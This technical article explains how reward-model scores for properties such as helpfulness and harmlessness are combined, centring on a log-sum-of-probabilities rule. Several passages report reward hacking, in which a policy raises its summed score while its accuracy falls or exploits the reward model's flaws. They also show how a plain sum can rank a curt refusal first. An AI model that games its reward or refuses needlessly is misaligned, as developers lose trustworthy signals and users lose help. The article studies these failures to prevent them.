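# When a sum of log-scores measures the chance that an output is good in every respect

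## Scores learned from comparisons, and why adding them can hide a failure

Developers of chatbots and other language models usually want an output to have several properties, such as being helpful, harmless, accurate and perhaps short, and they often score each property separately. But to choose between two outputs, or to train a model to write better ones, they need a single number, which is usually a weighted sum of the scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different sum. The method first turns each score into the logarithm of the probability that the output is good enough on that property, then adds the logarithms. Under certain assumptions, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good enough on every property. Whether the total can be interpreted this way depends a good deal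 on where the scores come from.

### From comparisons to scores

These scores mostly come from people choosing between two outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such comparisons are often easier and more reliable than marks on a scale. In a well-known example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with a language model and pick one of two possible replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The core data set held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only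 to drop the weakest preferences, and for the rest they used only which reply was picked.

The Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of such verdicts into scores. It assumes that each output y to a given prompt has a number r(y), its reward score, and that the chance of a judge preferring y to another output y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

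The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. The gap between two reward scores is therefore the log-odds that one output beats the other, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the preference probability. Logarithms are natural throughout.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen justifications for this curve. One of the simplest, which the paper traces to a 1955 paper by Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds therefore add along every chain, which is possible only if each item has its own number, its score, and the log-odds between two items equal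 the difference between their scores. The rival Thurstone–Mosteller model uses a slightly different curve, but in practice the two models usually give similar fits. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1928, for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

A language model can write too many different outputs for anyone to list their scores, as a chess federation lists its players' ratings, so a neural network, the reward model, computes the score from the text of the prompt and the output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard way to fit this network, which is to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons. A comparison's term in that average is 0.11 if the network gave the actual winner a 0.9 chance of winning, and 2.30 if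 it gave the winner a 0.1 chance.

This formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every output to the same prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The shift can differ from prompt to prompt, and no amount of comparison data can determine it. A reward score alone therefore doesn't show whether an output is good. A score of 4 might belong to the best possible output for one prompt and to a poor output for another, and a score of 0 does not mark a boundary between good and bad.

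The gaps between scores are meaningful if the model fits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences never run in a circle, a single score per output determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and comparisons are independent, with no effects of the particular judge. These assumptions often fail in practice. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Still, when they checked predicted against actual preferences, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did very well. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, and predictions became less reliable among high-scoring outputs. This lower reliability matters here because selection and training push toward high scores.

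The table below converts some probabilities into the scales that the rest of the argument needs. The log-probability is simply log p.

| Chance of winning, p | Odds | Log-odds | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.197 | −0.105 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.595 | −0.010 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.907 | −0.001 |

Reward scores are on the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit. Each step down the table adds a little over 2 to the log-odds. The log-probability cannot exceed zero, and it is already close to zero at p = 0.9.

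### Two uses for the combined score

Write u(y) for whatever single number comes out of combining the scores. Developers use it in two main ways.

The simpler one is best-of-k selection. It draws k outputs for the same prompt from the base policy, which is the model's distribution over outputs before anyone adjusts it towards high scores, and keeps the output with the highest u. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The worse one is selected only if all k draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^k, or about 3% when k = 5. Wang and colleagues used k up to 191 in their experiments.

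Best-of-k uses only the order of the outputs, so doubling u, or applying any other increasing function to it, leaves the winner unchanged. With several properties, though, transforming the separate scores before adding them can change the order, so the choice of combination rule still matters.

The other use is training. Developers adjust the model to raise the average of u, and they charge for moving away from the base policy. With π for the adjusted distribution and π₀ for the base policy, the aim is to maximise

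average of u(y) under π − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The second term is the KL penalty, and γ is its strength. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring output, so the model would lose its variety even if the score were perfect.

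With the penalty, the ideal result has a simple form. It is the base policy multiplied by exp(u/γ) and rescaled:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version. Solve the formula for u, which gives u(y) = γ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + γ log Z, and put this into the quantity to maximise. The base policy cancels, leaving γ log Z − γ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

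Take three candidate outputs to one prompt, a, b and c. The base policy likes a best and the combined score favours c.

| Output | Base policy | u | Ideal result, γ = 5 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| b | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| c | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The column for γ = 1 comes from multiplying 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 by e⁰, e¹ and e², which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15. A heavy penalty (large γ) keeps the distribution close to the base policy. At γ = 0.1, output c would have more than 99.9% of the probability, nearly the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. Adding the same constant to all three values of u leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor and the rescaling removes that factor. Unlike best-of-k, this kind of training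 depends on the size of the gaps in u as well as the order. At γ = 1, every extra point of score multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

Real training only approximates this ideal, and the penalty may be very light. Bai and colleagues set its strength to 0.001 and suspected that it hardly mattered. They also wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the raw reward score as u, except that earlier work had done so.

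### What a plain sum rewards

One way to avoid combining scores is to train a single reward model on comparisons of every kind, as Bai and colleagues did with helpfulness and harmlessness. But these two properties conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting verdicts on the other. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that reward models trained on both together frequently did worse than models trained on one. A natural alternative is to train separate reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system with one for helpfulness and another for safety.

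The common way to combine these scores is a weighted sum with fixed weights, such as w · r(helpfulness) + (1 − w) · r(harmlessness). This rule is compensatory, meaning that enough strength on one property makes up for weakness on another. For example, if a restaurant guide adds its ratings for taste and hygiene, a kitchen with superb food and rats in the pantry can score higher than one that is good on both, though few diners would prefer it. Giving hygiene a larger weight only raises the amount of taste needed to make up for the rats. Adding ratings for taste and low prices would make sense, because people do accept duller food to save money. But a sum is the wrong rule when the aim is an output that is good enough on *every* property.

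Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. For each property, they pick a reference response that an output must beat to count as good enough. Suppose one output beats the reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. A second output wins with probability 0.99 on harmlessness but only 0.45 on helpfulness, so judges find it less helpful than the reference more often than not. The unweighted sum of log-odds is 4.39 for both, because the odds multiply to exactly 81 in each case (9 × 9 for the first output, 99 × 9/11 for the second). KL-penalised training on this sum would therefore not favour the first output over the second.

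A case worse than a tie is easy to construct. Suppose a third output, perhaps a curt refusal, beats the reference on harmlessness with probability 0.999 and on helpfulness with probability 0.1. Its odds multiply to 111, so the plain sum ranks it first, although judges would prefer the reference on helpfulness nine times out of ten. This happens because the scale counts an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 on harmlessness, which hardly anyone would notice, as much as an improvement from 0.5 to 0.9.

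This can happen even when each score is limited. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with an equally weighted sum of scores for correctness, format and length. Within five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar case in a search agent, whose training score "looked healthy the whole time". Such failures are common but not inevitable. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found that they depend strongly on the model being trained.

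The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose takes two sentences to state. For each property, subtract the reference response's score from the output's score and take the logarithm of the sigmoid of the difference. Then add the results:

u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁(ref)) + log σ(r₂(y) − r₂(ref)) + …

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each sigmoid is the probability that the output beats the reference on that property, meaning that it is acceptable there. So the log-sum rule adds log-probabilities, while the plain sum adds log-odds. If the verdicts on different properties are independent for a given prompt and output, the log-sum rule's total is the log-probability that the output is acceptable on every property. Here are the three outputs again under both rules.

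| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum of log-odds | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 0.999 | 4.71 | −2.30 |

The refusal drops from first place to last, and at γ = 1 training would now favour the balanced output over the lopsided one by a factor of about 1.8. A higher probability on one property can still make up for a lower one on another. An output at 0.9 and 0.5 ties with one at 0.75 and 0.6, because both pairs multiply to 0.45. But a log-probability can't exceed zero, so even a certain win on harmlessness adds nothing to offset the refusal's 0.1 on helpfulness.

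## From a score to the probability of being good enough

With only one property, the log-sum rule has a single term, log σ(r(y) − r(ref)). Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation, "centred" because it subtracts r(ref). They derived it from a definition of what training should achieve. The formula does follow from their premises, but some of those premises are shaky.

### The derivation

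Suppose every output to a prompt is either good or not, and write p(good | y) for the probability that output y is good. Wang and colleagues want the trained model to sample from the base policy conditional on the output being good, which is equivalent to sampling from the base policy and discarding every output that isn't good. This is a modest goal, because if two outputs are both certain to be good, the trained model should keep the relative probabilities that the base policy gave them, even if one is much better.

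Bayes' rule turns the goal into a formula:

π(y | good) = π₀(y) · p(good | y) / p(good)

The denominator is the share of the base policy's outputs to the prompt that are good. It is the same for every output, so it only rescales the numerator. A slow way to sample from this distribution exactly is to draw outputs from the base policy until a judge rates one as good, and keep that one.

The ideal result of KL-penalised training is the distribution π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ) / Z. At γ = 1, this matches the goal, π₀(y) · p(good | y) rescaled, only if exp(u(y)) is proportional to p(good | y). So u(y) must equal log p(good | y), up to an additive constant that has no effect. For other values of γ, the paper generalises the goal to π₀(y) · p(good | y)^(1/γ), rescaled, which leads to the same u.

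At γ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which squares the probability, as if two independent judges both had to approve the output. Wang and colleagues list training settings for helpfulness with γ between about 0.02 and 0.14, so their exponents ran from about 7 to 49. At 49, an output with a 0.9 chance of being good gets a weight of 0.006, and one with a 0.99 chance gets 0.61. Training at these settings therefore favours outputs that would pass many independent verdicts in a row. The logarithm of p(good | y) is still the right u, but "sample the good outputs" describes the target literally only at γ = 1.

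What remains is to get p(good | y) from a reward score. This would be easy if people had labelled single outputs as good or bad. A model trained on such labels in the usual way learns the log-odds of "good" directly, and u is log σ(r). Comparisons give no such zero point, so the paper supplies one by definition: an output is good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model that has probability σ(r(y) − r(ref)), and therefore

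u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(ref))

### Why the score needs centring for each prompt

Comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant, so two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one scores a pair of outputs 0 and 2 and the other scores the same two outputs 10 and 12. This constant doesn't affect training on raw scores, but it does affect training on their log-sigmoids. Scores of 0 and 2 become −0.69 and −0.13, a gap of 0.57. Scores of 10 and 12 end up within 0.0001 of each other, while scores of −10 and −8 keep almost their full gap of 2. How hard training pushes on each prompt would therefore depend on an arbitrary constant from fitting the reward model. Subtracting the reference response's score before applying the log-sigmoid removes the constant, because both scores contain it.

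Wang and colleagues tested the two halves of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Centring alone performed the same as the raw score, as expected, since it only subtracts a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several S-shaped functions and also found that the centred versions won more often. Their explanation is different. They start training from the model that generated their reference responses, so centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. Both explanations could be right.

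### The shape of the curve

The centred score is t = r(y) − r(ref). The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the probability that the reference response is preferred to y.

| Centred score t | Probability of beating the reference | log σ(t) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

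Well below the reference, the curve is nearly a straight line with slope 1, so an extra point of reward score raises u by almost a full point. Well above it, the curve is nearly flat.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the flat part with two outputs that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their reward scores differ by 2.31, so with γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative probability of the better one by e^2.31, or about 10. The transformed scores differ by only 0.009, which gives a factor of 1.01. A reward model trained on noisy verdicts probably couldn't detect so small a difference reliably. The two factors differ more at the penalties used in practice. The factor is above 3,000 at even the heaviest penalty in the paper's raw-score helpfulness runs, and 1.6 at the lightest penalty in the transformed runs.

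None of this affects best-of-k selection on a single property, because the log-sigmoid keeps the order of the outputs.

The reference sets where the bend in the curve falls. If the reference is far better than anything the model writes, every output lies on the straight part, and the transformation does almost nothing. If it is far worse, every output lies on the flat part, and training has little left to gain. The paper recommends a level that is good, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. Its default is the 85th percentile of the scores of the base policy's outputs.

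### A reference that nobody wrote

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is a useless standard for helpfulness, so there they used the percentile. They sampled and scored 64 responses to each prompt, then trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores. The reference score is the predicted mean plus a fixed multiple of the predicted standard deviation. For the 85th percentile, that multiple is about 1.04 if the scores follow a bell curve.

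That number is the score of an imaginary opponent, which no judge has compared with anything. The Bradley–Terry model permits this because, in that model, only an opponent's score matters. But the resulting probability predicts the result of a comparison nobody can make, so nobody can check it directly. It is also easy to misread as a rank. An output exactly at the 85th percentile outscores 85% of the base policy's outputs, yet its probability of being acceptable is 0.5.

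A percentile also measures quality only relative to the base policy. Suppose the base policy answers a factual question correctly one time in ten, and correct answers score 4 and wrong ones 0. The true 85th percentile is then 0, so every wrong answer would count as acceptable with probability 0.5. The bell-curve formula does better here, but only by luck. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 1.2, so it sets the reference at 1.64 and gives wrong answers a probability of 0.16. On a prompt where the base policy is nearly always excellent, the same method would mark down many outputs that any user would be glad to have.

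Fu and colleagues compare each response with real reference responses, ten per prompt by default, rather than an imagined one. They average σ(r(y) − r(ref)) over these references, which gives the modelled chance of beating one picked at random. They train on this probability itself, without the logarithm, and found that one reference response was enough for good results. They also tested the log-sigmoid-centred transformation with the 85th percentile, on a small open model, Gemma2-2B. An AI judge compared the trained models with the starting model, and the win rates were corrected for length. Training on raw scores ended in collapse, with a win rate of 0.1%. The log-sigmoid-centred version avoided collapse but, at 47.6%, did not improve on the starting model. Fu and colleagues' own method reached 70.8%. Their KL penalty was 0.005, lighter than any in Wang and colleagues' helpfulness runs,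 which may partly explain the log-sigmoid-centred version's disappointing result.

Centring can make scores less useful for comparing outputs to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked how helpful human annotators had rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtracting the mean score of each prompt's reference responses lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because the set then included fewer responses to prompts with good candidates and more to prompts with bad ones. Taking the log-sigmoid afterwards would not have changed the selection, since it preserves the order of the scores. The size of the drop varied with which model wrote the references. The largest drop was for a reward model trained on comparisons. In theory,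 such a model's offset for each prompt is arbitrary, but here it evidently carried some information about quality. So two outputs to different prompts can have the same centred probability of 0.8 without being equally good.

### Better than the reference, or good enough?

Beating a reference is relative, but "good enough" sounds like an absolute standard. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that ordinary comparison data cannot show whether a response is good enough, because a judge who picks the better of two responses may think both are terrible. If all the responses are bad, best-of-k selection returns the least bad one. In their experiments, the number of selected outputs that fell below a minimum standard more than doubled as the number of draws rose from 1 to 32.

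Their remedy is to let judges reject every candidate, and to treat rejection as one more option with its score fixed at zero. An output's score r is then the log-odds of a judge choosing it over rejecting everything, and σ(r) is the probability that it is good enough for that prompt. This is Wang and colleagues' formula with "reject them all" in place of the reference response. The score can therefore be read as an absolute measure, provided that someone collects judgments that include the option to reject every candidate. Rho and Lee point out that one public data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but that its developers excluded those cases.

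Suppose judges see one output at a time and accept 90% of them. If a developer rebalances the data to equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, as is common in machine learning, every score falls by 2.2. An output that judges would accept 90% of the time then gets an estimated probability of acceptance of only 0.5.

Ties cause a subtler problem. A normal answer to a request for a soup recipe is exactly as harmless as "I can't answer that", so a judge forced to choose between them on harmlessness would have to pick at random. This gives the recipe a 0.5 probability of being acceptable and a u of −0.69, although it is clearly harmless. So u is not the log-probability that the recipe is harmless, but the ranking is unaffected because all equally harmless outputs get the same penalty.

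If judges may declare ties, the probability that an output is good enough depends on how we count them. Suppose 80% of judges call an output and the reference a tie, and 20% prefer the output. The chance that the output is better is 0.2 (logarithm −1.61), and the chance that it is at least as good is 1 (logarithm 0). Counting each tie as half a win, as Fu and colleagues do in their evaluations, gives 0.6 (logarithm −0.51). "Good enough" seems most naturally to mean "at least as good as the reference", but the Bradley–Terry model has no ties and so does not provide that probability.

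Preferences can also be circular. Suppose judges prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.9. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so every predicted preference probability is 0.5, even though b is very likely to be acceptable if the reference is c and very unlikely to be if it is a. The derivation up to u = log p(good | y) still holds, because it doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, and one could estimate the chance of beating a fixed reference directly. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that a model that learns each pair separately can represent circular preferences, but estimates the probabilities less accurately if a single score per output does exist, because it cannot pool information from other comparisons involving the same output. Direct estimation also needs a real response as the reference, because circular preferences don't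 give the ranking needed to define a percentile.

Even without circles, a single score can misstate the probabilities when annotators differ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each annotator has a private scale and the reward model learns one score from the average of their preference probabilities. Suppose two annotators each follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. One scores a 3 points above b and b 3 points above c, while the other scores all three equally. On average, a beats b with probability 0.73, and b beats c with the same probability. A score fitted to those two comparisons predicts that a beats c with probability 0.88, but the actual average is 0.75, because log-odds add up along the chain for each annotator but not for the averaged probabilities.

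### Are the probabilities right?

The formula requires σ(r(y) − r(ref)) to be a calibrated probability, meaning that outputs given 0.8 win about 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

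Reward models are fairly well calibrated on average. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models of two sizes in several ways and found calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. This test was favourable, because the researchers had chosen their training settings partly for good calibration on other data. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, and when they were confident they were slightly too confident. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a later version of RewardBench, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but this relation was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that one small slip can ruin a response in those areas, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness.

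A reward model can be accurate on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of output. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how often four reward models preferred responses with added jargon, vagueness, structure and similar features, and compared this with how often people did. The smallest discrepancy, for added structure, was about 15%. Training a policy against a reward model will favor the features that the model overrates. Fu and colleagues report that their reward model's probabilities matched actual win rates well until the policy began exploiting the reward model's flaws, so good calibration on ordinary outputs may not hold for the outputs that training later produces.

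Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model as the judge, and its calibration is much worse. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave 14 such judges 350 difficult pairs in which one response was correct and the other subtly wrong. The judges stated 90–100% confidence in many verdicts, but their accuracy on these was much lower. GPT-4o, by then an older model, was right 50% of the time with a calibration error of 0.39, which rose to 0.45 when the researchers read its confidence from the probabilities of its output tokens. Newer judges may do better, but the results don't guarantee it, since even the most accurate judge had a calibration error of about 0.12, the lowest of the 14. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) considers raw ratings by language models unlikely to be calibrated, but finds calibration more plausible after a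 statistical correction based on human labels.

A judge can also answer a yes/no question about a single output, such as "is this response good?". The probability of "yes" then looks like p(good | y), with no need for a reference. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that these probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, and that marks from 1 to 10 bunch near the top, with frequent ties. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one small model judged whether responses met written criteria, and its agreement with GPT-4o depended heavily on how its judgment was extracted. Its written verdicts agreed 52% of the time, its yes/no probabilities 77%, and a simple classifier trained on its internal activations 88%.

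Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how extreme a judge's yes/no probabilities are. They took the log-odds of "yes" from a 7-billion-parameter judge and compared responses that met a criterion with responses that did not. The average gap in log-odds was 22. After the sigmoid converted the log-odds to probabilities, the average gap was 0.7071, almost the same as the 0.7068 they got by rounding every verdict to 0 or 1. A judge that made no errors would have a rounded gap of 1. If this judge erred equally often on both kinds of response, it was wrong about 15% of the time, even though its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

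### Errors near zero

Overconfidence does the most harm at the bottom of the scale. The probability in each row below is off by 0.09, so all the rows count equally toward expected calibration error.

| True probability | Reported | Shift in log-odds | Shift in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +2.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | +0.36 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −2.40 | −2.30 |

Overconfidence distorts the raw score, which is on the log-odds scale, equally at either end. The transformation removes nearly all of the error at the top and almost none at the bottom. With γ = 1, reporting a probability of 0.99 when it should be 0.9 raises an output's weight by a tenth, while reporting 0.01 when it should be 0.1 divides the weight by ten. With γ = 7, the smallest value in Wang and colleagues' helpfulness runs, the first error doubles the weight and the second divides it by ten million.

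The judge that Fan and colleagues studied shows how large this can get. If its gap of 22 is centered on zero, a typical "no" has log-odds of −11, so the reported probability is about 0.00002 and its logarithm is about −11. But if half of the responses meet the criterion and 15% of verdicts are wrong, a response that gets a "no" has about a 0.15 chance of meeting the criterion, and its log-probability should be about −1.9. The most extreme verdicts are probably more reliable than that, but hardly enough to justify −11. The sigmoid turns such a judge's scores into probabilities near 0 or 1, and the logarithm then restores the exaggerated confidence only for "no" verdicts.

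A floor under the reported probability would limit how much a single verdict could lower the score. With a floor of 0.05, for example, no verdict could subtract more than 3 points. The rule would then treat a 0.04 chance and a 0.0004 chance the same, but few judges can tell them apart anyway.

When only one property counts and some outputs are clearly acceptable, errors in probabilities near zero change little, because outputs at 0.1 and 0.01 both rank below one at 0.9. These errors matter on hard prompts, where every output is unlikely to beat the reference, so the errors determine the ranking. They matter more when scores for several properties are summed, because a single mistaken term of −11 outweighs anything the other terms can contribute.

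## From separate probabilities to the probability of being good in every respect

Wang and colleagues treat several properties much as they treat one. The trained model should still sample from the base policy conditional on the output being good, but an output now counts as good only if it beats the reference response on every property. The right u is then the log-probability that it does. Reward models give only a separate probability for each property, so computing the joint probability from these requires one more assumption.

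### The assumption and the derivation

For a prompt x and an output y, let Gᵢ be the event that y is acceptable on the i-th of n properties. Joint acceptability is the event G₁ AND G₂ AND … AND Gₙ.

Wang and colleagues call it "an impossible task" to build the log-probability of this conjunction from the separate rewards alone. For example, suppose ten judges assess an output, nine find it helpful enough, and nine find it harmless enough. If the same judge cast both rejections, nine judges accept the output on both properties, so the joint probability is 0.9. If two different judges cast them, only eight do, and the joint probability is 0.8. The separate probabilities are both 0.9 in either case.

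The general rule for two events is

p(G₁ AND G₂) = p(G₁) · p(G₂ given G₁)

The last factor is the chance that a judge who found the output helpful enough also finds it harmless enough. Anthropic's comparison data can't provide it, because each comparison records a verdict on only one property.

Wang and colleagues therefore assume "independent judgements". For a fixed prompt and a fixed output, the verdict on each property is independent of the verdicts on all the others. Then p(G₂ given G₁) is just p(G₂), and the same step works for every further property:

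p(G₁ AND … AND Gₙ | x, y) = p(G₁ | x, y) × … × p(Gₙ | x, y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each factor is the sigmoid of a centred score, so

u(y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(ref))

This is the log-sum rule. The references for different properties need not come from the same response.

With three or more properties, multiplying the separate probabilities can give the wrong joint probability even when every pair of verdicts is independent. Suppose a judge's verdicts on accuracy and tone are like two fair coin flips, and the judge approves the length only when exactly one of the other two verdicts is favourable. Each verdict is favourable half the time and any two are independent, but all three are never favourable together. The joint probability is therefore 0, while the product is 0.125.

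For a fixed output, the chance comes from the judges, who differ from one another and from day to day. One way to satisfy the independence assumption is to draw a new judge at random for each property, which makes the verdicts independent. But "good in every respect" then means that n separately drawn judges, each assessing one property, would all approve. The probability of this can differ from the probability that a single user would approve of every property, since a user who dislikes an output may mark it down on everything. If a property is a matter of fact, such as whether a calculation is correct, the output already determines whether it holds. The probability can then only express the reward model's uncertainty, and the assumption is that the model's errors on one property are unrelated to its errors on another.

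Courts are wary of this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10), a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10), and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards may well be more likely to have moustaches.

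A sum of logarithms can also give a joint probability without independence, if each term is the log of the right conditional probability. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a model to estimate the probability that a simulated robot has not yet broken an unknown safety rule, written as a product of one factor per time step. Each factor is the probability that the run is still safe after the step, divided by the probability that it was safe before. Multiplying the factors cancels everything except the final probability, however strongly the steps depend on each other. The method works because people label whole runs as acceptable or not, so the model learns the joint probability directly. The equivalent for chatbot outputs would be for judges to label whether an output is acceptable on every property at once.

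### Independent for each output, not across outputs

The assumption can hold even if helpful and unhelpful outputs are harmless at different rates. For example, the base policy might answer a risky request in full half the time and refuse the other half.

| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
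| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Within each row, the verdicts are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the correct result. Across outputs, the two properties are strongly negatively correlated, so multiplying their average probabilities would give 0.25, nearly three times the correct value. The log-sum rule avoids this error because it multiplies probabilities for one output at a time.

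Pooling can also cause the opposite error, making the product of the separate rates too low. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 language models writing tasks with up to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and used a program to check each constraint. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly uncorrelated and describes joint success as approximately the product of the separate rates. But 0.41 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, roughly one-seventieth of the observed rate. The 41% average pools very different models. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 met 80% of constraints and Kimi K2.6 met 16%, so the strongest few models probably account for most of the joint successes.

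The product does much better within a single model, provided that each separate rate is measured on outputs produced with all the instructions present. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested six models on writing tasks with up to ten instructions in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). When they measured each instruction's success rate in isolation and multiplied the rates, the predicted rate of following all ten was off by 0.34 on average. When they measured each rate with the other nine instructions also present, the average error fell to 0.02. An instruction can be much harder to follow when others are added. In a parallel test on programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

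A developer combining reward scores does not have this problem, because every reward model scores the same finished output. The problem would arise if someone estimated helpfulness from outputs written to be helpful and harmlessness from a separate set written to be harmless, then multiplied the two estimates.

### Two outputs with equal log-odds

The balanced and lopsided outputs that Wang and colleagues compare can now be worked through in full.

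| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.99 |
| Log-odds | 2.197, 2.197 | −0.201, 4.595 |
| Sum of log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.81 | 0.4455 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Chance of failing on at least one property | 0.19 | 0.55 |

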